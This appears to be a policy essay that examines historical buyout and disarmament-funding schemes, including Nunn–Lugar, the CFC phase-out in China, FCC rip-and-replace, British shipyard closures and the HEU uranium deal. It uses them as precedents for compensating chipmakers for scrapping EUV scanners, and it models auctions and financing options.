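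By then the United States had spent $99.7 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003). That is about $109,000 for each motor the plant would have emptied, and it had emptied none. In 1997 the Pentagon's own experts had initially rated most of Lockheed Martin's proposal as high risk, because nobody had used the closed-chamber method at production scale. They also warned that Russian environmental permits could take much longer and cost more than the company expected. The Pentagon went ahead with the design and site works before it had the land, and its agreement with Russia did not make anyone responsible for obtaining it.

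Russia still had to destroy the motors, so the Pentagon expected to spend up to $44.9 million on temporary storage and on improving Russia's existing sites for burning them. It agreed to reimburse Russia for burning the fuel only after the work was done, instead of paying contractors to build a plant. Russia could accept these terms only because it already had places to burn the motors, though it needed American money to make them good enough. A crew can dismantle a scanner in the fab where it stands, so nobody has to build a special plant or win over the neighbours, and a donor could pay per machine from the start.

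The two failures together cost $195 million, about 4% of what Congress had provided for the programme up to fiscal 2003. That is not a terrible rate for an untried programme in a secretive country, but both losses were avoidable. GAO found that key posts in the Pentagon office responsible for overseeing costs and schedules were vacant from 1998 to 2003. The Pentagon also delivered its fiscal 2003 annual report to Congress more than 11 months late, according to GAO's *FY 2003 Annual Report on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2003).

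After 2003 the Pentagon divided each project into three phases, and a senior official had to approve each phase before more money went out. American and Russian officials also met twice a year to check that each side could still do what it had promised. GAO considered these controls a real improvement, although no control could remove the risk that a host government would stop cooperating. It also pointed out that the Pentagon did not review completed projects, so it had no regular way to learn from them, including the successful ones.

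### Whether the aid paid for new missiles

In 1996 Representative Gerald Solomon told the House that giving Russia Nunn–Lugar money "is freeing up other money". He objected that Russia was building new missiles while Americans paid to scrap the old ones. Five years later Donald Rumsfeld, the incoming defence secretary, made a similar complaint.

Whether he was right depends on what Russia would have done without help. Suppose it had planned to spend $100 million on scrapping old missiles and $300 million on building new ones. If the United States paid for the scrapping, Russia could spend all $400 million on new missiles. If Russia had planned to spend nothing on scrapping, the aid would get the old missiles scrapped without freeing any money for new ones.

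Senator Nunn replied that Russia got equipment and never cash. That made it hard for officials to pocket the aid or spend it on tanks, but it does not answer this charge, because a free crane saves a government the price of a crane if it would otherwise have bought one.

Other supporters said that Russia would have left its old missiles in place and modernised its forces anyway. This is the better answer, since Russia had little money in the 1990s and cared more about new weapons than about destroying old ones. It is less convincing for the missiles that START already required Russia to destroy, because the administration had admitted that Russia could probably destroy those without help. The administration also argued that the main new Russian missile, the SS-27, did not threaten its aims because it carried only one warhead. American negotiators had spent years trying to move Russia away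 from large missiles with many warheads, which they thought more likely to tempt one side into striking first.

Opponents wanted to make the money conditional on Russia's conduct in Chechnya, its arms sales and its dealings with Iran and Cuba. In 1996 the House rejected Solomon's amendment to do this, 220 to 202. Supporters thought that about $400 million a year was too little to change Russian policy, and that Russia would refuse the money on those terms. Nobody knows how much Russia would have spent on dismantling without help, so the amount the aid freed for other uses can't be calculated.

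The charge would be stronger for scanners than it was for missiles, because most of the money would be compensation and the owners would want it in cash. An owner that received €1.7 billion for ten EUV scanners could spend it on expanding in a country outside the agreement, or on a type of machine the agreement did not cover. The agreement would have to limit the machines themselves. Tracing the money would not help much, because the owner could spend the compensation on something harmless and buy the machines with other funds.

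### Why Russia ended the arrangement

Russia's umbrella agreement ran for seven years at a time, and the last extension was due to end in June 2013. In October 2012 the Russian foreign ministry announced that it would not renew it on the old terms. Russian officials said their country could now pay for the work and they wanted an arrangement between equals. They had also long disliked being liable for accidents and letting Americans into sensitive sites.

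The United States had mainly offered money, which no longer mattered much to Russia. Measured in dollars, Russia's economy was about ten times larger in 2012 than in 1999, and the Obama administration was asking Congress for only $68.3 million to eliminate missiles in Russia and Ukraine in fiscal 2013. The United States and Russia signed a narrower protocol that allowed some nuclear security work to continue, but by November 2015 that work had nearly stopped too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

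American access to Russian sites depended largely on American aid, so it faded along with the aid. A scanner owner such as TSMC would need a donor's money much less than Russia did in the 1990s. Inspectors' rights at a fab should therefore come from the agreement and continue after the payments end.

The programme continued elsewhere, and by 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much of its money outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. Nearly 60% of the programme's budget request for fiscal 2016 was for biological work, such as securing dangerous germs in laboratories and detecting outbreaks. Biological work is still the largest part, while missile elimination gets only a few million dollars a year. The Pentagon requested about $283 million for the programme for fiscal 2026, roughly 30% of the original $400 million adjusted for inflation.

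### The smallest of the scanner bills

Nunn–Lugar paid almost entirely for work and hardly ever for the value of a weapon. Russia, for example, received nothing for the lost value of its missiles. One exception came in 1997, when the United States bought 21 nuclear-capable MiG-29 fighters from Moldova because it feared Moldova would sell them to a country seeking the means to deliver nuclear weapons.

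The programme is therefore a precedent only for covering the cost of dismantling scanners, which is small compared with the value of the machines. That cost would still be substantial for a programme of Nunn–Lugar's size. The upper estimate for dismantling every EUV scanner in the world is €7 billion, nearly as much as Congress authorised for the Pentagon's programme in its first 21 years, without adjusting for inflation.

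Competitive bidding would also be harder to arrange for scanners. The Pentagon could invite several American companies to bid for a disposal plant, since many firms know how to build one. A donor would depend on ASML's engineers to take EUV scanners apart, so the company could charge almost any price once an agreement had set a deadline. Governments would do better to agree a fixed fee per machine with ASML before they sign the agreement.

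## Buying factories and machines in order to destroy them

The best precedents for paying the much larger cost of the machines are schemes that paid owners to close or scrap working factories and equipment. Three such schemes shut chemical factories in China, removed Chinese equipment from American phone networks and demolished British shipyards. They paid owners on very different terms and raised the money in different ways.

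### Closing China's CFC plants

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Chinese factories used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, and used halons, a related group of gases, in fire extinguishers. China would not join without money. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano 2003) describes how China and India argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of stopping it. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply, and China ratified the following year. Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

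The Fund pays "incremental cost", the extra cost a country bears because of the phase-out:

incremental cost = cost with the phase-out − cost of the same service without it

A refrigerator factory's incremental cost is the price of new equipment plus any extra cost of the new coolant. A chemical plant that closes for good buys no new equipment, so its incremental cost is mainly the profit it gives up, plus redundancy pay and demolition, less the proceeds from whatever the owner can sell. The Protocol's members listed the early retirement of production plant among the costs the Fund could cover.

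The 2010 deadline kept that cost down. Suppose a plant earned $1 million a year and closed in 2003. It would have had to close by 2010 anyway, so it lost seven years of profit, worth $4.9 million at a discount rate of 10%. If it could have run for another twenty years, the loss would have been $8.5 million. Scanners have no legal end date, so their owners can claim profits for as long as the machines would last. Governments could set an end date well in advance and pay only for scanners destroyed before then, though owners would argue that the end date itself took their property.

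In 1999 the Fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China about $150 million to end its CFC production over roughly the next ten years. After inflation, that is about the price of one new EUV scanner. Output had peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, according to a UN press release reposted by Global Policy Forum, so the price was about $2.70 per kilogram of peak yearly output. China closed 36 or 37 plants, depending on the account, at about $4 million each. The Fund paid a single sum for the whole industry, so it did not have to settle what each plant had lost.

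The Fund first financed projects one company at a time. The World Bank, one of four agencies that manage the Fund's projects, found this slow and expensive, and it left China's total output uncontrolled. Chinese industrial ministries also had an incentive to overstate their industries' use of the chemicals, because higher figures could bring more money. Later, the Executive Committee approved a plan for a whole industry and released the money in yearly tranches. China received the next tranche only if it had met its reduction target.

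China's environment agency, then called SEPA, had to divide the reductions among the plants. It gave CFC producers quotas, lowered the total every year, and let producers sell their quotas to each other or to the government. It also held a yearly reverse auction, in which factories offered to close all or part of a production line for a price in yuan per kilogram, adjusted for how much the chemical harms the ozone layer. SEPA accepted the lowest offers until that year's money ran out and paid each winner its asking price.

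Zhao and Ortolano credit the quotas and auctions with much of the fall in output. By 1999 halon production was about 44% below its 1995–97 average. They also think competition gave factories a reason to bid close to their costs, but this probably overstates the effect of competition. A factory that is paid whatever it bids does best by bidding above its cost, and only the risk of being undercut by a rival keeps its bid down. There were three dozen CFC plants, so that risk was real. A plant could stay out of the auction, but its quota would shrink every year.

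According to the World Bank (2014), monitors verified that companies had switched to other substances and certified that they had dismantled the old equipment. Some of this work was done machine by machine. Tobacco factories used CFC-11 to puff up the leaf, and UNIDO's *Project Completion Report for Tobacco Sector Plan for CFC-11 Phase-out In China* includes a schedule for dismantling 73 lines in 58 factories. China closed its last ordinary CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early, but kept making about 550 tonnes a year for asthma inhalers.

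The Fund made a similar deal for HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses. In 2013 it promised China up to $385 million to end production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. (UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives $380 million.) China then closed five lines, which removed 88,000 tonnes of capacity but only 58,864 tonnes of output, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). About a third of the capacity had therefore been idle. Paying to close idle capacity can be worthwhile because the owner could otherwise restart it, just as a fab could restart a sealed scanner.

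China also had to ensure that plants taking the money did not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, which the Protocol allows. The Fund insisted on dismantling because the same equipment could serve a banned use or a lawful one, as scanners can. A scanner fund that let owners keep their machines to make phone chips would have to inspect them for as long as they lasted.

The closures did not end CFC production permanently. From 2013, monitoring stations detected rising emissions of CFC-11, and researchers traced more than half of the increase to China. An expert panel advising the Protocol's members thought new, unreported manufacturing was the most likely cause, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal producers. The Fund had bought out the known plants,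 but a small workshop can make CFC-11 with ordinary chemical equipment. No such workshop can build an EUV scanner, so a scanner buyout should last longer, provided ASML's sales remain under control.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In 2020 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to reimburse smaller phone and internet companies for removing equipment that threatened national security. In practice this meant working equipment from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. Carriers with up to ten million customers could apply, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal rules.

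The FCC pays for removing, destroying and replacing the old equipment. It does not pay for the old equipment's value or for lost profit, because a carrier with a new network keeps its customers. Carriers could use the FCC's published catalogue of typical cost ranges or submit their own estimates with supporting documents. Reviewers compare each invoice with the catalogue and consider whether the new equipment does much more than the old.

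The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC at first offered most carriers about 40% of their costs. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC then raised the allocation of carriers with up to two million customers to 100% and gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish. Level 3, a larger company, received less than 30% of its approved estimate.

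By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified the work complete for 53 of the 126 applications with that deadline. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the original estimates. It had given 26 participants more time, and then another four (Neenan 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). About 35% of the carriers that filed updates had trouble obtaining new equipment, twice the share six months earlier.

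In September 2026 the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan, partly thanks to a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.57 billion. In the headline, it said the loan supported the programme's "completion", but in a separate notice the FCC (2026) still required progress reports by 28 September.

Some of the delay came from bad weather, permits and a lack of workers. But a carrier with 40% of the money could not sensibly tear out a network its customers were using, and a fab would behave the same way. Scanner owners should not have to give up their machines until the fund holds the full amount or has a firm right to borrow it.

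Carriers must make the equipment permanently inoperable and may not send it abroad in working order. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends keeping detailed inventories, transport records and certificates of destruction, and using American disposal firms registered under the arms-export rules. A carrier that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation must repay everything it received. In May 2026 the FCC also proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that had refused to let inspectors into two sites. Having to repay the whole sum would deter the owner of a €240 million scanner far more than a fine of that size.

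### Buying up British shipyards

In the 1930s the British shipbuilding industry paid for its own shipyard closures because it had far more capacity than it could use. In 1934 Walter Runciman, the trade minister, told the House of Commons that shipbuilders had not filled more than half of their building berths at any time in the previous ten years, and that in 1933 they had work on only 5% of them (Hansard, 1934).

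The shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow took the problem to Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, and in February 1930 the industry set up the company National Shipbuilders Security. It had £10,000 in capital and could borrow up to £3 million, according to newspaper reports in the archive Papers Past. It borrowed to buy yards and close them, and the surviving yards repaid the debt through a levy of about 1% on their sales. Runciman spoke of it in Parliament as a separate company and passed on its assurances, though MDWiki's *National Shipbuilders Security* calls it a government body.

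The first yard National Shipbuilders Security bought belonged to Napier and Miller. The company sold the contents and demolished the yard, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry. It soon bought Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, which was perhaps the most modern in Britain when it opened in 1906. A trade notice kept by Maritime History of the Great Lakes lists eight yards in north-east England that the company was buying for scrap, with 39 berths and a capacity of 276,000 tons a year. By May 1935 it had acquired 27 yards (Hansard (1935)).

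The company set a basic price for the building rights of yards that went into liquidation. Many owners were close to bankruptcy and had little bargaining power. Demolition showed that a yard had closed, and covenants on the land barred later owners from building ships there, often for forty years. A covenant on a cleanroom would be less useful, because a firm could install new scanners in another building.

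The scheme reduced capacity, but it paid owners, not workers. The closure of Palmers' yard caused mass unemployment in Jarrow and led to the Jarrow March of 1936, in which about 200 men walked to London. When Britain then rearmed, it was short of some kinds of shipbuilding capacity, and the remaining warship builders fixed prices at the taxpayer's expense. If an agreement on AI ended after some years, the fabs that had kept their scanners would be in a similarly strong position until ASML could supply their rivals.

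### Price lists and appraisals

The simplest way to buy scanners is at fixed prices from a list, as Britain did with handguns. This works best for goods that are numerous and nearly identical. Scher and colleagues raise the idea of buying AI chips outright, and a price list would suit that well because one Nvidia H100 chip does the same work as another. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

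Scanners are few and varied, and the same model can be worth far more in one fab than in another. A buyer offering a fixed price would overpay owners who would have sold for less and fail to attract those who want more. An appraiser could value each machine separately, but the total for the example fab's ten scanners would range from €0.8 billion to €9.7 billion, depending on the measure chosen.

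An auction avoids that choice because owners name their own prices, but the buyer still needs a fair way to compare machines. SEPA weighted each kilogram by the harm it would do, so a kilogram of one common halon counted three times as much as a kilogram of CFC-11. A scanner fund could rank bids by price per unit of output. Suppose one owner asks €200 million for a scanner that prints 160 wafers an hour, and another asks €260 million for one that prints 230. The first bid is €1.25 million for each wafer per hour of capacity and the second is €1.13 million, so the more expensive machine is the better purchase.

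### An auction among five fabs

Suppose five fabs, A to E, each have ten identical EUV scanners. An owner sells all ten or none, because a fab with only a few scanners left would not cover its costs. Fab A has old customers and thin margins, and its owner would accept €200 million a scanner. B's owner would accept €300 million and C's €450 million. D is the example fab, whose owner would need €770 million a scanner to cover lost profits after selling the fab's other tools. E makes mostly AI chips, and its owner wants €1 billion a scanner.

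The buyer accepts the lowest bids until it has enough scanners, and pays every winner the price asked by the cheapest losing bidder. This rule encourages honest bids. If a seller willing to accept €200 million bids €400 million instead, it will not be paid more, because a competitor's bid sets the price, but it may lose a sale it wanted to make.

| Scanners wanted | Sellers | Sellers' minimum | Price per scanner | Buyer pays |
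|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | €2.0 billion | €300 million | €3.0 billion |
| 20 | A, B | €5.0 billion | €450 million | €9.0 billion |
| 30 | A, B, C | €9.5 billion | €770 million | €23.1 billion |
| 40 | A, B, C, D | €17.2 billion | €1 billion | €40.0 billion |
| 50 | all five | €27.2 billion | no limit | no limit |

The auction works quite well when the buyer wants ten of the fifty scanners. When the buyer wants thirty, it pays more than twice the minimum the sellers would have accepted. When it wants all fifty, there is no losing bidder to set the price, so each owner can ask for whatever it likes.

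Paying each winner its own bid, as SEPA did, might not save money, because sellers would have no reason to bid honestly. Chipmakers know a lot about each other's businesses. If A, B and C guessed that D would not sell its scanners for less than €770 million each, they would all ask for slightly less than that. The buyer would again pay about €23 billion for thirty scanners, instead of the €9.5 billion they would cost if everyone bid honestly.

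At a fixed price of €240 million, the cost of a new machine, only A would sell. A fixed price of €450 million would buy thirty scanners for €13.5 billion, well below the auction's total, but the buyer would have to know in advance the lowest price C would accept. Raising the offer step by step would not reveal that price, because owners who expected a higher offer would wait.

Fewer bidders would raise the bill. If D stayed out, E's bid would set the price for thirty scanners at €1 billion each, and the bill would rise from €23.1 billion to €30 billion. The same could happen with every seller bidding and no collusion if one firm owned both C and D. The firm could bid more than €1 billion for each of D's machines, which it did not expect to sell anyway. E's bid would then set the price, and the firm would earn an extra €2.3 billion on C.

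Open collusion would cost far more. The five owners could agree that D and E would ask for €2 billion a scanner. A, B and C would then sell at that price for a total of €60 billion and share some of it with D and E. Yearly rounds like SEPA's would make this agreement easier to keep, because the owners could see whether anyone had broken it and punish them in the next round.

The real scanner market looks more like this example than like the Chinese CFC industry. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron own nearly all the EUV scanners in commercial use. If TSMC still has about half of the 350 or so machines, an auction could buy 100 without its participation, but not 200. In China, more firms own immersion scanners, but state funds hold large stakes in many of these firms, so Beijing could decide what they all bid.

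A buyer can keep bids down by announcing a maximum price, but this only works if the buyer can do without the machines. Governments that have promised to scrap an exact number of scanners cannot refuse to buy. They could set a maximum price and also announce that, if the auction fails, they will choose the fabs themselves and pay what a court would probably award. For the example fab that might be €170 million a scanner, which would give owners a strong reason to bid reasonably. In China, the shrinking quotas put similar pressure on plants that held out.

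An auction may also pick a mix of sellers that the parties cannot accept. If A, B and C were all South Korean, the cheapest thirty scanners would all come from one country. If the parties allowed no country to lose more than twenty scanners, the buyer would have to choose D instead of C, and the sellers' minimum would rise from €9.5 billion to €12.7 billion. National Shipbuilders Security faced a similar problem in Britain, and told Runciman that it tried to spread its purchases evenly across the shipbuilding districts.

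### Choosing a buyer

The host government is the obvious buyer because it can order a fab to grant access and already regulates and taxes the owner. But if other countries supply the money, the government has little reason to bargain hard with its own firms. A common fund would compare bids from different countries and could refuse the most expensive, but it could not force a fab to sell.

China's CFC closures combined the two. The Fund agreed a total with the government, and the government bought out the plants. Later agreements with the Fund kept that structure. In one HCFC text published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the country must meet its conditions at least eight weeks before the Committee meets to release a tranche, and it must accept independent verification. If the work costs less than planned, the Fund pays less. This rule protects the donors but gives the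 country little reason to save money. The country would have more reason if its government could keep part of any saving.

ASML could also be the buyer. It would be the most useful one, because it knows where its machines are and what condition they are in, has the engineers to remove them, and already sells refurbished ones. Inspectors would also have to watch it most closely, because it is the only firm that could make a scrapped scanner work again. Its new machines are sold out, so an old one full of good parts would be valuable to it.

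ASML would have other conflicts of interest as the buyer. It depends on a handful of customers and would be reluctant to offer them a low price, especially when spending public money. It could also favour its best customers when deciding which machines to buy first. It could not easily finance the purchase of 100 scanners. It would do better as a contractor, with the common fund paying it a fee for each machine. The fund would own each scanner from the moment the fab switched it off, so ASML could not resell it or keep the mirrors.

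### Charging the fabs that keep their machines

Scrapping some scanners makes the rest more valuable. In the earlier levy example, scrapping 100 scanners cut yearly sales of advanced chips to about €285 billion at the old prices. If scarcity then raised chip prices by 10%, the owners of the remaining scanners would take in about €29 billion more a year, nearly all of it profit. One year's gain would exceed the €24 billion cost of replacing the scrapped machines.

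A levy on the surviving fabs, like the one the shipyards paid in the 1930s, would charge only the firms that stand to gain from the closures, unlike a levy on all chip sellers. That gain is hard to measure because chip prices rise and fall for many reasons, so a percentage of sales, which the shipyards paid, would be easier to collect. The surviving fabs might also gain nothing. If the same agreement cut demand for AI chips, prices could fall, and the fabs would be paying the levy on top of their own losses.

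Competition law would prevent chipmakers from setting up such a scheme on their own. Irish beef processors once planned to cut their capacity by a quarter, with the firms that stayed open paying the firms that closed. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the plan's purpose was to restrict competition. Governments would therefore have to set the levy, in the agreement or in their own laws, and forbid the owners to discuss prices or output with each other.

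## Paying with credits, swaps and replacement capacity

A buyout fund must pay the full price of each scanner in cash. Governments have sometimes paid for disarmament and pollution control in other ways, by selling what was left of the weapons, replacing a service the old equipment provided, offering to cancel debts, or issuing credits that private companies wanted to buy. Somebody still bore the cost each time, though often not the governments that signed the agreement.

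### Selling the uranium from Russian warheads

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States should buy the uranium in Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. In February 1993 the American and Russian governments agreed to do this with 500 tonnes of the uranium over 20 years, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

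Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel is 4–5%. At full speed, Russian plants mixed 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year with 885 tonnes of uranium containing much less uranium-235 to make 915 tonnes of reactor-grade material. The Russian state company Tenex sold this to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which supplied American power companies. The US government owned USEC until 1998, when it sold the company to private investors.

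The price had two parts, as Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, explains from his position as a State Department adviser:

payment = enrichment work × price per unit + natural uranium × its price

Enrichment work is the effort needed to concentrate the uranium-235. The 500 tonnes represented about 92 million units of this work, worth $7.5 billion at the opening price of $82.10 per unit. The two governments expected the natural uranium to bring in roughly another $4 billion, for a total of about $12 billion.

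USEC paid promptly for the enrichment work but had to pay for the natural uranium only when it used or sold that uranium, and it could do neither. American uranium producers had brought a trade case against cheap Soviet imports, and the settlement kept Russian natural uranium out of the US market while the price was below $13 a pound. The uranium piled up at USEC, and Russia received nothing for it, although it made up a third of the value of the deliveries.

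Russia stopped shipping for much of 1997 and again from late 1998. In March 1999 the two governments and five companies reached a settlement. The United States paid $325 million for the natural uranium from the previous two years. Three Western companies received options to buy most of the later uranium at a market-linked price with a minimum, and Russia could take back whatever they did not buy.

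The price of enrichment work also caused trouble, and the two sides changed the rule several times.

| Years | Price per unit of enrichment work |
|---|---|
| 1995–1996 | $82.10 |
| 1997–2001 | rose with US inflation to about $90 |
| 2002 | $90, carried over from 2001 |
| 2003–2009 | a discount from published market prices, averaged over three years |
| 2010–2013 | a revised formula with a different mix of prices |

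The contract price rose to about $90 while the market price fell to the low $80s, according to World Nuclear News' *US and Russia agree amendment to HEU deal*. In 1999 USEC, by then a private company, considered resigning from the programme unless the government paid it $200 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). The government interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped the demand. The later formula followed the market, with a three-year average to soften swings. Any scanner payment spread over several years would need a similar rule, because chip prices can move just as sharply.

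Shipments also stopped in May 2000. A Swiss trading company, Noga, had won an arbitration award against Russia over an unrelated oil deal and was trying to use American courts to seize Russia's uranium and earnings. Russia resumed deliveries after President Clinton issued an order protecting both. A scanner fund that paid state-owned fabs through foreign banks might need similar protection.

USEC received the last shipment in December 2013. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *Looking Back*, Tenex estimated the total revenue at up to $17 billion, with about $13 billion going to the Russian treasury. The $17 billion includes natural uranium that Russia sold or took back, so part of it was not cash. Even so, the treasury received about as much as Congress had appropriated by 2012 for all its threat reduction programmes in the former Soviet Union.

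USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) claims that the programme worked "at no cost to taxpayers". That leaves out the $325 million and another $157 million that USEC had paid for earlier natural uranium while the government still owned the company. American uranium companies also lost sales, which hurt their workers. USEC closed one of its two enrichment plants, in Ohio, partly because Russian material had replaced so much of its output. The Energy Department then planned to spend $630 million, partly to keep the plant ready to restart.

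In 1999 nationalist members of Russia's parliament argued that the price was far too low and wanted to withdraw from the deal. Rybachenkov, then a foreign ministry official, defended the deal before them, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But the money was clearly important to Russia after the 1998 financial crisis, when the money made up almost 3% of federal revenue.

Russia declined to extend the deal beyond 2013, saying its own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus. Economics probably mattered too. Russia had to use about 4 million units of enrichment work a year to prepare the weaker uranium, and the finished product contained only 5.5 million. During the 1990s, American trade rules let Russia sell large quantities of enriched uranium in the United States only if it came from warheads. From 2014 Russia could sell ordinary reactor fuel directly to American power companies,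 up to 20% of the market, so it had less reason to dilute weapons uranium.

Access to the American market was therefore part of the payment. It cost the US government little, and it lost its value once Russia could get access without giving anything up.

### What a scrapped scanner is worth

Diluted uranium is valuable to a power company, but a bomb maker would have to enrich it again. A scanner cannot be made harmless and keep its value, because the parts that buyers would pay for are the ones that let it print advanced chips.

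An EUV scanner weighs roughly 180 tonnes. Even at an average of €2,000 a tonne, the metal would sell for only €360,000, or about 0.15% of the price of a new machine. The mirrors, lasers and wafer stages are worth far more, but mainly to ASML and its customers. If a shortage of mirrors were limiting ASML's output, reusing mirrors from scrapped machines would help it build more scanners.

Governments could allow ASML to reuse parts as spares for scanners already under inspection. They would also have to limit its sales of new machines, because each reused part would free a new part that ASML could build into one. If the reusable parts were worth a tenth of the price of a new scanner, the example fab's ten machines would yield €240 million, only 14% of the €1.7 billion a court might award. The fab's other tools would be easier to sell and might bring in €2 billion, but a buyer outside the agreement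 could use them to expand its own chip production.

A scanner's salvage value could therefore pay for taking it apart, and perhaps a little more, but it could not replace compensation.

### Replacing the heat and power from three reactors

By 1992 Russia had shut all but three of its thirteen plutonium production reactors. Two of the three were at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk, both closed cities in Siberia. Together they made up to 1.2 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 300 warheads. They also supplied heat and electricity to nearly 300,000 people in cities where winter temperatures can fall to −40°C, so Russia could not simply switch them off.

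In 1994 Russia promised to close the reactors by 2000, but the agreement never took effect because Russia and the United States could not agree on who would pay for other sources of heat and power. Under a cheaper plan agreed in 1997, the two governments would share the cost of changing the cores so that the reactors no longer made weapons-grade plutonium. The United States spent about $42.5 million studying this between 1994 and 2001, before both sides abandoned it.

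In 2003 the United States agreed to pay for rebuilding one fossil-fuel plant and constructing another, while Russia would pay for fuel, running costs and dismantling the reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the $466 million estimate was out of date and that the cost might reach $1 billion. Inflation and Russian wages were partly responsible. But the Americans had also not asked Russia to contribute to the cost of the plants, because they feared that it might fail to pay and delay the closures, so Russia had little reason to control costs. GAO recommended that the Energy Department consider asking Russia for money, but the State Department disagreed.

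Russia also rejected two interim measures. One was to keep the reactors off for longer each summer, when the cities needed less heat, so that they made less plutonium. The other was $21 million for safety improvements, which the Energy Department had offered because experts considered the reactors among the most dangerous in the world. Russia instead asked the Americans to finish the power plants faster.

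Some of the delay had more ordinary causes. The Russian nuclear ministry, the company that ran the Zheleznogorsk reactor and a Siberian power company argued for nine months over the value of the land for the new plant. Seventeen organisations had a role in managing the programme. GAO also worried that Russia might keep the reactors running longer than necessary to protect thousands of jobs, and the Energy Department had no plan for the workers.

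The programme eventually succeeded. Russia had permanently closed two of the reactors by January 2009, according to *Elimination of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Production*, a page from NNSA, the US agency that managed the work, and it closed the third in 2010. The reactors ran eight to ten years past the original deadline and, at 1.2 tonnes a year, could have made about ten tonnes of plutonium in that time, although the 1997 agreement barred Russia from using it in weapons and let American inspectors check the stores.

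A fab owner would also want the replacement working before giving up the old equipment, because customers who need chips every week could not easily wait for a new factory, just as Seversk could not easily wait for heat. A scanner agreement that promised replacement output would therefore need to arrange it before setting a date for scrapping, and it should make the host government or the owner pay part of the construction cost.

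### Cancelling debts

A creditor government can cancel part of a debt if the debtor spends an agreed sum on something the creditor wants. Suppose Russia owed another government €100 million, and the creditor expected to recover only €70 million. If Russia spent €80 million on dismantling weapons and the creditor cancelled the debt, the creditor would give up an expected €70 million and get €80 million of work. Russia would save €20 million and could spend the €80 million at home in its own currency. The creditor gains from the work only if Russia would not have done it anyway.

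Poland had already shown that debt swaps could work. From 1992 several governments cancelled part of its debt, and Poland paid the equivalent into a fund for environmental projects. In 2002 the G8 governments listed debt swaps as one way to contribute to their Global Partnership, and the US Congress authorised the president to cancel some of Russia's Soviet-era debt in return for spending on non-proliferation.

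Swaps never became a major source of money for the Partnership. Creditors had to accept a loss, finance ministries disliked setting a precedent, and Russia soon stopped needing debt relief because oil prices rose. In August 2006 Russia repaid its remaining Soviet-era debt to the main creditor governments, about $22 billion, ahead of schedule.

Taiwan and South Korea don't need debt relief from other governments, but a chipmaker may owe money to a bank that its own government controls, as is common in China. If the total payment were €1.7 billion and the example fab still owed a state bank €1.0 billion for its scanners, cancelling the loan would leave €0.7 billion to pay in cash. The bank would bear the loss, which its government would probably have to cover. Commercial lenders would have no reason to cancel loans unless a government paid them.

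Owners might borrow heavily against their scanners once they expect a swap, so the agreement could exclude loans taken out after the cut-off date.

### Carbon credits for a waste gas

Factories that make the coolant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed. Companies in richer countries bought the credits and counted them against their own emissions.

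Destroying the gas cost about 22 cents for each credit, while a credit could sell for $16, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* Nineteen of the projects that destroyed the gas earned half of all the credits the mechanism had issued.

If HFC-23 made up 3% of a coolant plant's output by weight, each tonne of HCFC-22 coolant came with 30 kilograms of this waste gas. Burning that gas cost about $77 and earned 351 credits, which brought in about $4,200 at $12 each. The credits were probably worth more than the coolant, so a plant could profit by making coolant that nobody needed, or by running its equipment in a way that produced more waste.

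The UN officials who wrote the rules had foreseen this. They gave credits only to plants with a record of past production, and limited the amount of coolant and the rate of waste that could count. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) describes these safeguards as an attempt to set a realistic baseline, the amount of gas a plant would have made without the credits.

They did not work well enough. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used monitoring data from the registered projects and found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. The campaign group EIA (2010) pointed out that several plants produced almost exactly the amount of coolant that qualified for credits each year, whereas their output had been lower or more variable before. Either pattern alone could have an innocent explanation, such as changing demand for coolant,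 but together they are hard to explain without the credits.

The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the rules. Some economists later argued that the rules also gave plants too few credits for some of the gas they destroyed, and that this roughly offset the excess credits. If so, the scheme did little harm to the climate overall. But a plant that made extra waste to earn extra credits was still paid for damage it chose to cause.

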